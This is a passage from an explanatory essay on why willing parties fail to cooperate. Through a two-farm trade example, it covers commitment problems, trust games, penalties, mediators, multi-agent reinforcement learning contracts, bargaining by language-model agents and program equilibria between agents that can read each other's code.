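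*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build an artificial superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. In Fearon's model, war would break out for this reason only if the state falling behind expected a large shift in power while it could still prevent it, and the leader could not credibly promise to limit how it used its advantage.

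### The trust game

Fearon's states break agreements whenever they gain from it, but people often don't. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) tested this with a game now called the "trust game". Two anonymous players each have $10. The first can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever the first player sends. The second player then decides how much to return. The pair play only once, with no contracts or punishments, and even the experimenters don't know who chose what. If both players cared only about money and knew this of each other, the second would return nothing, so the first would send nothing.

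According to EconPort's summary of the same title, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 second movers whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned at most $1 and 12 returned more than their partners sent. On average, first movers who sent $5 got back $7.17, and those who sent all $10 got back $10.20.

First movers lost about 50 cents each on average. Every dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total, so the pairs gained an average of $10.32 out of a possible $20, and second movers kept all of that gain. First movers were slightly too trusting for their own profit, although more trust would have made the pairs richer. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that first movers also lost money on average in many later experiments. Since sending money is often a bad investment, some people may send it for other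 reasons, such as generosity.

Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a report on what the original players had done. First movers sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but now made a profit of $1.10. Reading the report seems to have affected second movers more than first movers. The evidence is weak, because there were so few pairs and the increase in what second movers returned was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

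### Repeating the trade

If the two farms make the same trade every year, A can threaten never to deal with B again after a broken promise. B then gains 15 in the season when it cheats and loses 80 − 30 = 50 in every later season. Let δ be B's discount factor, the weight it gives to next season's income relative to this season's. B does at least as well by keeping its promise if

15 ≤ 50δ / (1 − δ)

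which means that δ must be at least 15/65, or about 0.23. Most farms could easily meet this condition. But the discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be no next season. If B values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's but has only a one-in-four chance of still farming there, its δ is 0.225, and it cheats.

A may also find its threat hard to carry out. After B has cheated, both farms would be better off with the secure even split than with no deal. If B expects A to accept that split, B loses only 30 in each later season by cheating, and δ has to be at least 1/3 to deter it. If B expects A to forgive it completely, the threat doesn't deter B.

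Permanent punishment is also a poor response to accidents. If B's hired hand leaves the pump running one year in twenty, permanent punishment ends a valuable trade after 20 seasons on average, although B never meant to cheat. A could instead refuse to deal for one season and then resume trading. This works if δ is at least 0.3, and both farms lose much less when the breach was an accident.

Repetition can't help Fearon's gunslingers, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. It also can't help A if one season at 20 would bankrupt A, because A would then be unable to retaliate.

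### Delivery in stages

The farms could also split a single trade into instalments. Suppose they exchange tractor time for water week by week, and A always delivers first. If B cheats on one instalment, A cancels the rest, and both get their no-deal income for the remainder of the season.

If A delivers in four equal instalments, B would gain 3.75 by cheating on the last one, when it has no further deliveries to lose. If A expects this, it will not deliver the last instalment. B then has nothing to lose by cheating on the third, and the same reasoning applies to the second and then the first. Smaller instalments towards the end reduce the problem.

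| Instalment | Share of the trade | B's gain from cheating | B's loss from cancelled instalments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 7.5 | 25 |
| Second | 38% | 5.7 | 6 |
| Third | 9% | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 3% | 0.45 | 0 |

B now gains from cheating only on the last instalment, and the gain is 0.45, or $45 if the units are hundreds of dollars. A mild dislike of breaking promises would be enough to protect a trade that adds 100 to the farms' joint income. If both farms know that B does not mind breaking promises, the reasoning back from the last instalment still applies.

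Staging works only if the parties can divide the goods and exchange them in step. If A's fields need ploughing in April and the water matters only in July, A's whole delivery still comes first. Fearon mentions a similar limit in a note on strategic territory. In his model, war over such territory is possible only if even the smallest feasible transfer causes a large jump in the odds of victory. If the states can trade the land in small enough pieces, they can adjust those odds gradually and avoid war.

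### Penalties and different beliefs

When the farms can't deliver in stages, B can offer to pay a penalty if it takes the water. Suppose A thinks B is only 40 per cent likely to keep its promise, while B knows the figure is 95 per cent. With an enforceable penalty of 10, the trade is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 to A, the same as the even split. A slightly larger penalty makes A prefer the trade. B expects to pay the penalty one time in twenty, an average of about 0.5, in return for a deal worth 30 more to it than the even split.

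| Penalty | Value of the trade to A | B's income if it cheats | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 95 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 85 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 53.6 | 79 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 62 | 65 | 1.5 |

A penalty of 10 compensates A but doesn't deter B, which would still earn 85 by cheating and only 80 by keeping its word. If the penalty is above 15, B earns more by keeping its word, and A should also become more confident that B will perform. With a penalty of 30, A gets at least 50 whatever B does, so it no longer needs to judge B's honesty. If the penalty is above 60, A earns more when B fails than when B performs, which gives A a reason to tamper with the water meter.

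The penalty is attractive because the farms disagree. Each unit of it is worth 0.6 to A and costs B only 0.05, so it works partly as a bet on B's conduct. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a general result about agreements of this kind. Two players with different goals and beliefs jointly build a machine that will act for both. They might tell it to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities, but Critch shows that this generally leaves gains for both unused. A Pareto optimal machine has to maximise

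*w*₁·P₁(*o*)·E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂·P₂(*o*)·E₂[*u*₂]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the players agree on at the start, and *o* is everything the machine has observed so far. P₁(*o*) is the probability player 1 assigns to those observations, given the machine's actions, and E₁[*u*₁] is player 1's expected utility under player 1's own beliefs. The machine therefore gives more weight over time to the goals of whichever player better predicted what it observed.

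In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from an even split. With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy, because seeing red makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's.

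A gave a probability of 60 per cent to B breaking its promise, and B gave it 5 per cent. If B breaks the promise, A has predicted better, and Critch's formula multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 12. If B keeps it, B's relative weight grows by a factor of about 2.4. A penalty for breaking the promise similarly shifts income toward A in the case that A thought more likely than B did.

This result doesn't contradict the no-trade theorem, which assumes that the parties started from the same probabilities. Critch's players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But their gains may exist only in their own estimates. If the cake is actually equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average, less than they would get by sharing. The farms' penalty avoids this weakness because it makes a productive trade possible. With a penalty of 10, A averages 50 and B 83 if A's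 estimate is right, and they average 77.5 and 80.25 if B's is right. In either case, neither farm does worse than under the even split.

Critch also warns that the players may have reason to misstate their beliefs. A farm that thinks B is 60 per cent reliable would accept the trade without a penalty, but it could claim to think B is only 40 per cent reliable to get one.

### Contracts between learning agents

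AI researchers have tested similar arrangements in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs act in a shared environment and each learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents under specified conditions. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

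In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector and its victim then each get −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents have a reason to sign because they prefer −1 to −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in which no agent relies on empty threats maximises total reward. The proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is largest. In the farm example, if A could make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could take 130 of the 160 and leave B with 30. The result fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

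Experiments tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns no reward, so the contract pays an agent for each piece it removes. In another, Emergency Merge, an ambulance pays the cars ahead to let it through.

A standard learning algorithm with contracts worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. So the researchers first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts, to learn what each contract was worth, and then taught them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, this method nearly always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise total reward. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game where the agents rarely got in each other's way and selfish training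 did best. But the researchers designed the contracts by hand and the agents chose only the size of the payment, so these results are little evidence that agents could write a suitable contract themselves.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) quantifies how much reward agents must exchange to resolve such a conflict of interests. In the farm example, the threshold is 20 per cent of income. If each farm gives the other that share, B gets 80 whether or not it cheats, and with any larger share B earns more by keeping its word. In *History Matters* (2026), agents pay one another from limited balances, and an agent that can't afford the payment for a plan has to choose a cheaper one. Penalties have the same limit, since a promise to pay 16 means little if the farm's bank account is empty. But the agents in *History Matters* aim to maximise the group's total reward,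 so the paper doesn't show what selfish agents would do.

### Mediators

Agents can let a third party act for them instead of changing the payoffs. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside selfish agents. An agent can either choose its own action or commit to the mediator, which chooses for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit, and defects for an agent that commits alone. An agent therefore risks nothing by committing. Without a mediator, the trained agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With one, they committed about 96 per cent of the time, and the mediator nearly always cooperated for them.

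With three or more agents, a mediator that only maximises the total reward of the agents that have committed to it can encourage free-riding. In a three-agent public goods game, each contribution costs 1, and the agents share twice the total equally. This "naive" mediator contributes on behalf of the committed agents whenever at least two have committed. The third agent can then stay out and collect 4/3, more than the 1 it would get by joining.

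Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained a "constrained" mediator under two further conditions. Agents that commit must do at least as well as they would by staying out, and agents that stay out must do no better than they would by committing. In theory, when just two agents commit, this mediator should contribute only 75 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected reward of the agent that stays out to 1. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time. With ten agents, average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.005 with the naive mediator to 0.827 with the constrained one.

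An agent may also have good reason to distrust a mediator designed to benefit the group as a whole. In another game, the second agent can give up its payoff of 2 to raise the first agent's payoff from 2 to 5. The naive mediator learned to choose this sacrifice, and the second agent learned never to commit. The constrained mediator mixed the two outcomes, and both agents committed almost every time. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) had earlier introduced a mediator that tries to help the agents who delegate to it without making any of them worse off. When its model of the agents' preferences was wrong, results fell only to about the level reached without a mediator, because agents could still act for themselves.

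One of Ivanov and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the farm trade. Cooperation in the first of two rounds lowers the first agent's payoff by 1 and raises the second's by 4, and cooperation in the second round raises each agent's payoff by 2. The first agent committed in the first round only 1 per cent of the time when agents could decide separately in each round, but 99 per cent of the time when a commitment covered both. A is in the same position if it can sign up for April and July together, because its gain in July outweighs its loss in April.

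### Binding plans, and tests with language models

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both payments and mediators. They argue that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice, and that an altruistic mediator may fail when group and individual interests conflict sharply. In their design, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals; otherwise, each agent acts freely. This is a conditional commitment, because it binds each agent only if the others also commit. The agents learn to consider how their proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. Zhu and colleagues report higher rewards in their tests than with independent learning, contracts or mediators.

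Christoffersen and colleagues objected to an earlier design in which agents bind themselves to actions without payments. An agent will agree to such a plan only if it benefits from the plan itself, so no agent in Cleanup would agree to spend its time clearing waste while others ate the apples. The farms don't need payments for their trade, because each gains 50 from it. But if the best plan required a sacrifice from B alone, B would want payment from A.

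*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on six language models in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a version of the trust game in which both players choose at once. In single games without any remedy for defection, all the models defected throughout. The paper compared four remedies: playing repeatedly with the same partner, meeting new partners whose past conduct the agents could see, delegating to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance, and signing contracts with payments. Contracts and mediators were the most effective. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed from round to round.

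In theory, all four remedies can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Their results may differ because some require players to predict more than others. In repeated play, cooperating benefits a player only if the partner will reward it later, whereas a suitable contract can make it beneficial immediately, whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful agents became more common, and cooperation under these remedies increased, which suggests that it didn't depend on agents being naive or generous.

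### Trusting the enforcer

The contracts, mediators and binding plans in these experiments work partly because they are enforced automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't break a contract, since the program itself changes the rewards. Ivanov and colleagues run their mediator centrally so that no agent can pretend to commit and then act differently, though they suggest that cryptography might work instead. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the environment carries out the plan. These experiments therefore show whether agents can find and accept good deals when promises are binding, but not how to make them binding.

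In the farm example, a water court might enforce the penalty, so A's decision would depend partly on trust in the court rather than in B. If A thinks the court would collect the penalty only half the time, a penalty of 10 is worth 5 to A after a breach, and B has to offer a penalty of 20 to persuade A.

This can still be an improvement. The court has no stake in the water, and A may be able to learn more about the court from its record in other cases than it can learn about B. One trusted court can also serve hundreds of farms that know nothing about each other. But B could now gain by bribing an official, and B has to trust the court as well. Suppose the court fines nine in ten farms that cheat, but also one in ten that keep their promises. The penalty must then be above 18.75 to deter B. At 20, it costs B an expected 2.8, even though B keeps its word 95 per cent of the time. If the court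 made no mistakes, a penalty of 16 would deter B at an expected cost of 0.8.

States often have no court that can compel them to keep a promise, but they can rely on repeated dealings or small steps, or reduce the shift in power that makes the promise doubtful. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. This is how he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Software agents that can read each other's code may have another option, because each could check the other's commitment.

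## Incompatible demands between parties willing to cooperate

Even with a perfect water court, the farms could lose their trade by disagreeing about how to share its gains. Suppose neither farm would lie or cheat, and each knows what the well and the tractor are worth to the other. In the Nash demand game, each farm names the income it wants without seeing the other's demand. If some division of the well and the tractor gives both farms what they asked for, they carry it out. Otherwise, they make no deal and each gets 30.

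A might demand 90, which means the whole well and half the tractor. That would leave B with 40, more than the 30 it gets without a deal, so A may expect B to accept. B can reason the same way and also demand 90. No division gives both farms 90, so they make no deal and each gets 30 instead of the 80 it would have got from the trade.

The game has many equilibria. If B demands 40, A does best by demanding 90, and if B demands 90, A does best by demanding 40. Every other pair of demands on the part of the Pareto frontier open to the farms is also an equilibrium, so each farm has to guess how firm the other will be.

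### How expectations set demands

Suppose A thinks B will demand 40, 80 or 90. The table shows what A can expect from making each of these demands.

| A's view of B (chance of demanding 40, 80, 90) | A demands 40 | A demands 80 | A demands 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably fair (10%, 80%, 10%) | 40 | 75 | 36 |
| Probably yielding (85%, 10%, 5%) | 40 | 77.5 | 81 |
| Probably firm (5%, 5%, 90%) | 40 | 35 | 33 |

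Demanding 90 instead of 80 gets A 10 more if B yields and demands 40, but 50 less if B demands 80. A should therefore demand 90 only if it thinks B is more than five times as likely to demand 40 as 80. If each farm wrongly thinks the other will probably yield, both demand 90 and the deal fails. Each has underestimated the other's resolve, meaning its readiness to hold out for what it wants.

Demands can also clash when both farms' estimates are correct. Suppose each farm can demand only 40 or 90. In the only equilibrium where both farms use the same strategy, each demands 90 with probability 5/6, so their demands clash 69 per cent of the time. Each farm averages 40, the same as it would get by always demanding 40.

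A farm that looks firm gets better terms, so each farm has a reason to commit early. A could sign a contract to supply a crop that it can grow only with the whole well and half the tractor. If B hears about the contract in time, B does best by asking for 40. But if B has already signed a similar contract, neither can back down. Farms that negotiate face to face can usually revise their demands, but the problem returns just before a deadline, when there is no time for another offer.

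### Two mistakes that need opposite corrections

In an assurance game, a party refuses to cooperate when its suspicion exceeds its threshold, so two friendly parties can fail to cooperate because each overestimates the other's hostility. In the demand game, they fail to agree because each expects the other to give way. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts these mistakes in relations between states.

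| | Assurance game | Dispute over shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The other party is hostile | The other party will give way |
| Result | Both refuse to cooperate | Both demand too much |
| Evidence that would help | Signs of goodwill | Signs of firmness |
| What a dishonest party pretends | To be friendlier than it is | To be firmer than it is |

Reassurance can therefore backfire in a dispute over shares. Suppose B thinks A is 40 per cent likely to demand 40, 50 per cent likely to demand 80 and 10 per cent likely to demand 90. B then does best by demanding 80, and if A does the same, they trade. But if A first tries to reassure B by saying that it values the trade highly and wants to avoid a quarrel, B may conclude that A will probably yield, as in the second row of the earlier table, and demand 90. A then either still demands 80 and loses a trade that would otherwise have happened,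 or gives way and gets 40 instead of 80.

Firmness can do similar damage in an assurance game. If B already fears that A wants to ruin it, A's contract to grow a water-intensive crop looks to B like preparation for taking all the water.

When the farms fail to agree, an outsider can test which mistake they have made by offering A a lock on B's pump. If A still refuses the trade but would accept a larger share, the dispute is about terms.

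States often need to convey both that they are resolved enough to carry out a threat and that they are not so hostile that they would attack even if the other side complied. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot unless someone stops works only if that person believes stopping will prevent the shot. The two messages can also concern different issues. In Yoder's example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China will support or challenge the wider economic order.

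Yoder gives three conditions under which one state has reason to reassure another. The second state must be unsure of the first's goals, those goals must not be so opposed to the second's that the first would rather press its demands at once, and the second must be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the first. In the farm example, A might protect itself by drilling a second well that lowers B's water. If A couldn't do this, B would gain nothing by reassuring A and would do better to look firm.

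Yoder also argues that it is harder for a state to prove goodwill than to prove resolve. A hostile state that is growing stronger has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of goodwill. If the same state threatens to fight over a disputed asset, the threat is believable because the state will be even more willing to fight later. Honest signals of goodwill also tend to do more harm to the sender. A peaceful state that disarms becomes more vulnerable, while a leader who makes a public threat and means it loses nothing by making it.

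The comparison relies largely on the kinds of signal that scholars have described so far, and Yoder accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. The argument is less convincing when Yoder claims that bargaining states have reason to be honest about their priorities because this wins them concessions on the issues they care about most. Negotiators may also feign interest in an issue to use it as a bargaining chip.

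### Different standards of fairness

Parties can also make incompatible demands because each asks for what it sincerely considers fair. In the original farm example, the farms are in symmetric positions, so any impartial standard gives each of them 80. But in the earlier case where the farms can pay each other and A has sold its ploughing equipment, A would get only 10 without a deal. Suppose A thinks fairness means equal incomes and demands 80, while B thinks it means an equal division of the surplus and demands 90. Together, these demands exceed the 160 that the trade would produce by 10, so the farms make no deal and lose the surplus of 120.

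*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies this problem in AI agents that different organisations train separately. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria in which the players disagree about which is best. A welfare function ranks outcomes for the group as a whole, and normative disagreement arises when the agents have learned to follow inconsistent welfare functions.

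Their simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Both get nothing if they go to different concerts.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standard that recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | Largest total |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Best result for the worse-off player |
| A coin toss that both can see | 3 | 1.5 | Largest product of the payoffs (Nash's solution) |
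| Different concerts | 0 | 0 | None |

If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial standard would allow the coin toss, and the players could settle on it. With the payoffs in the table, each agreement can be defended on a reasonable principle.

Stastny and colleagues compared four games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate:

- the repeated prisoner's dilemma
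- the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid, earn 1 for any coin they collect and lose 2 whenever the other takes a coin of their colour.

The other two were bargaining problems:

- the concert game above, played repeatedly
- a new coin game with two kinds of coin. Both agents must reach a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. Always sharing the cooperation coins gives the largest total, while a standard that also values equality lets the disadvantaged agent take some disagreement coins.

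They used two learning methods. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour while accounting for how this will change what the other learns. In the second method, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and switches to the punishing policy when it detects a defection. The researchers trained some of these agents to maximise total reward, and others to maximise total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

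They then paired agents from separate training runs. These pairs generally cooperated in the two social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, pairs with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. The evidence is weaker for LOLA in the new coin game. Nearly all LOLA agents in that game learned a fairly equal division, so even the standards classed as different were similar and caused little extra failure.

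In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way of responding to a different standard, though they did not treat it as defection. In the new coin game, they sometimes treated an attempt to be fair as defection and punished it. In this kind of misperception, the observer sees the action correctly but misjudges the reason for it.

### Agents that can change standards

Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can act on more than one standard. Each agent starts with one standard from a list and picks again at random if it detects that its partner is following another standard on the list. It punishes its partner only when the partner's action fits no standard on the list.

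In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* also gives scores for the new coin game, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under one of the standards.

| First agent's standard | Second agent: total only | Second agent: equality only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
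| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent cared only about the total and the second also cared about equality, they scored 0.12. Making the second agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making the first adaptive raised it to 0.91. But when the standards were reversed, the agents scored 0.92 without any adaptation. The likely reason is that two standards clash only when each gives its holder a larger share than the other would. If farm A had wanted to divide the surplus equally and farm B had wanted equal incomes, they would have demanded 70 and 80, which the trade could easily provide.

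### The trade-off between exploitability and robustness

An adaptive agent can cooperate with more kinds of partner, but a partner that refuses to adapt can exploit it. The next table shows the average payoffs in the concert game, ignoring the rounds that agents spend finding a common standard. A rigid player insists on the standard that favours it, and a flexible player accepts either standard.

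| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Player 1 rigid | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

This is a demand game again, with standards in place of amounts. A player does better by being flexible with a rigid partner and rigid with a flexible one. Being rigid is the better choice if fewer than one in three of a player's possible partners are rigid, so newcomers to a population of flexible agents have a reason to insist on their own terms. If agents play both roles equally often and copy whichever approach earns more, about a third of them end up rigid and one pairing in nine fails.

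Stastny and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose player 1 insists on the largest total and player 2 insists on equality, and each standard would be an equilibrium if both players shared it. Player 1 cannot average more than 2 in this mismatch, because it would then also gain by breaking away from an equal arrangement, and that arrangement would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 cannot average more than 1. Both agreements are better than payoffs of 2 and 1, but if player 2 adapts to reach one of them, player 1 has a reason to insist.

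This limits what the players can gain by trusting each other more. In an assurance game, two normal players who come to trust each other both get their favorite outcome. Here, a player that trusts its partner's idea of fairness may get an agreement, but on the partner's terms. It also can't easily be flexible only with sincere partners, because an opportunist can adopt whichever principle benefits it most.

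A player can limit the damage by accepting only impartial standards. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two possible agreements, one worth 15 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, the other worth 1 and 11. The second would not be the best agreement under any impartial standard, so a flexible player 1 could still refuse it. Each of their agents knew the other's rewards and had a list of standards written by the researchers, advantages that real negotiators may lack. A different approach is to make disagreement less harmful through a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a game is played that leaves every party at least as well off however the original game would have gone.

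### Demands by language-model agents

Tests with language models suggest that willingness to cooperate and firmness in bargaining are separate traits. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including the Nash demand game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, but when models played each other, cooperative and uncooperative models alike demanded an average of between 32 and 51 per cent of the amount available. Because average demands varied so little, a weak relation between cooperation and demands would be hard to detect.

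Averages this low also suggest that agents may often ask for too little. If two agents each demand 40 per cent, they reach a deal but leave a fifth of the money unclaimed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs using Bayesian statistics. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, the Bayesian programs pressed for the largest gain and often rejected offers, and people made concessions out of fairness.

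Equal division is another cautious choice. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that negotiating agents asked for identical quantities of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, the agents did worse than they could have because their projects had different needs.

Similar agents seem to find compatible demands more easily. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 276 pairs of open models play five rounds of a game in which two players each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if their demands total more than a dollar. They also measured how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same texts internally. On their main measure, complete similarity predicted earnings about 30 per cent higher than no similarity did. The relation remained after they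 controlled for differences in the amounts demanded, so similar demands alone do not explain it. But the study is correlational, and something else about how developers built the models may explain both the similarity and the earnings.

Similarity between players helps less when one of them has to give way. Two copies of a model can split a dollar by each demanding half, but in Bach or Stravinsky they fail to coordinate if both insist on their preferred option or both yield. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single games without communication. The copies beat the theoretical benchmark in most kinds of two-player game, but the open models fell below it in Bach or Stravinsky.

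When a game is repeated, players can resolve conflicting preferences by taking turns. In an early test of this, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option even when its partner alternated. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked but did not act on the prediction. Later models varied widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

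Talking and reasoning can both make agents more likely to insist on their preferred outcomes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication consistently helped in the prisoner's dilemma but could worsen coordination in Bach or Stravinsky. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), agents almost always coordinated when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player began choosing its own preferred option and coordination declined. The order of options in the prompt may have affected this result.

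More information can also encourage larger demands, because an agent that has information about its partner's limits can judge how far to push. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes negotiations of up to six messages between two copies of GPT-5.1. With full information, the agents made a final offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and 13 of those offers asked for more than the same agent's previous proposal. With only coarse information, they made five final offers, two of which asked for more. These numbers are small.

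Organisations might try to prevent such clashes by giving their agents the same standard of fairness, but *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) found that negotiating agents did not consistently follow the ethical framework researchers had given them. An agent could also test how flexible its partner is. The agent in *ConventionPlay* (2026) keeps signalling a better convention if its partner seems able to adapt, and otherwise conforms. It did as well as other agents when paired with fixed partners, and better than them when paired with adaptable ones. This persistence helps both partners if both benefit from the better convention, but in a bargaining problem an agent could use the same test to find out which partners will accept a smaller share.

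## Commitments between agents that can inspect each other

A court lets farm A make a bargain with farm B, a neighbour it distrusts, but A then has to trust the court. Suppose instead that each farm hands control of its pump and tractor to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A can then use a program that keeps the bargain only if B's program will keep it too, even if A distrusts B. Game theorists call this an open-source game.

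Each program can keep the bargain, or cheat by taking three quarters of the good it promised the other farm. If both cheat, the deal collapses and each farm gets 30.

| | B's program keeps the bargain | B's program cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A's program keeps the bargain | A 80, B 80 | A 20, B 95 |
| A's program cheats | A 95, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If the programs could not read each other, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and two self-interested farms would both cheat.

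### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, and calls it CliqueBot.

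If both farms submit CliqueBot, each earns 80. If B switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so A's program cheats and B gets at most 30. B therefore has no reason to switch, even if it cares only about this season's income. A's program only compares the two texts, so it doesn't have to analyze B's code. It does need its own text, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions two ways to provide it: the program can access its own code directly, or the programmer can write it so that it reproduces that code.

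CliqueBot's weakness is that even harmless differences end cooperation. If B's programmer adds a blank line, renames a variable or uses another programming language, both programs cheat, although each would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself. A farm that corrects a fault in its program also ends cooperation unless the other farm makes the same change at the same time. The farms must therefore agree on an exact text in advance, which neighbours can do but strangers whose programs are interacting for the first time can't.

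### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more tolerant program looks at what the other program will do instead of how it is written. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, because it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

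Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. Both proof searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S.

If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Anyone can verify this conditional by reading the two programs, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, so both programs find that proof and cooperate.

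The 2014 paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* based cooperation on this kind of reasoning. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) extended it to proof searches with a length limit and found that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two programs can differ in layout, variable names and even length limit, as long as the proofs fit within their limits.

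Such programs can also behave in ways that their designers would not expect. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect both defect, even though the program sounds more generous than DupocBot. Löb's theorem applies again, this time to the statement "both programs defect", because if that statement has a proof, both programs find it and defect. Critch and colleagues concluded that the outcomes of even single open-source games are poorly understood, and listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues have since solved one of these problems and had a computer check their proofs.

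### Cooperating after a simulation

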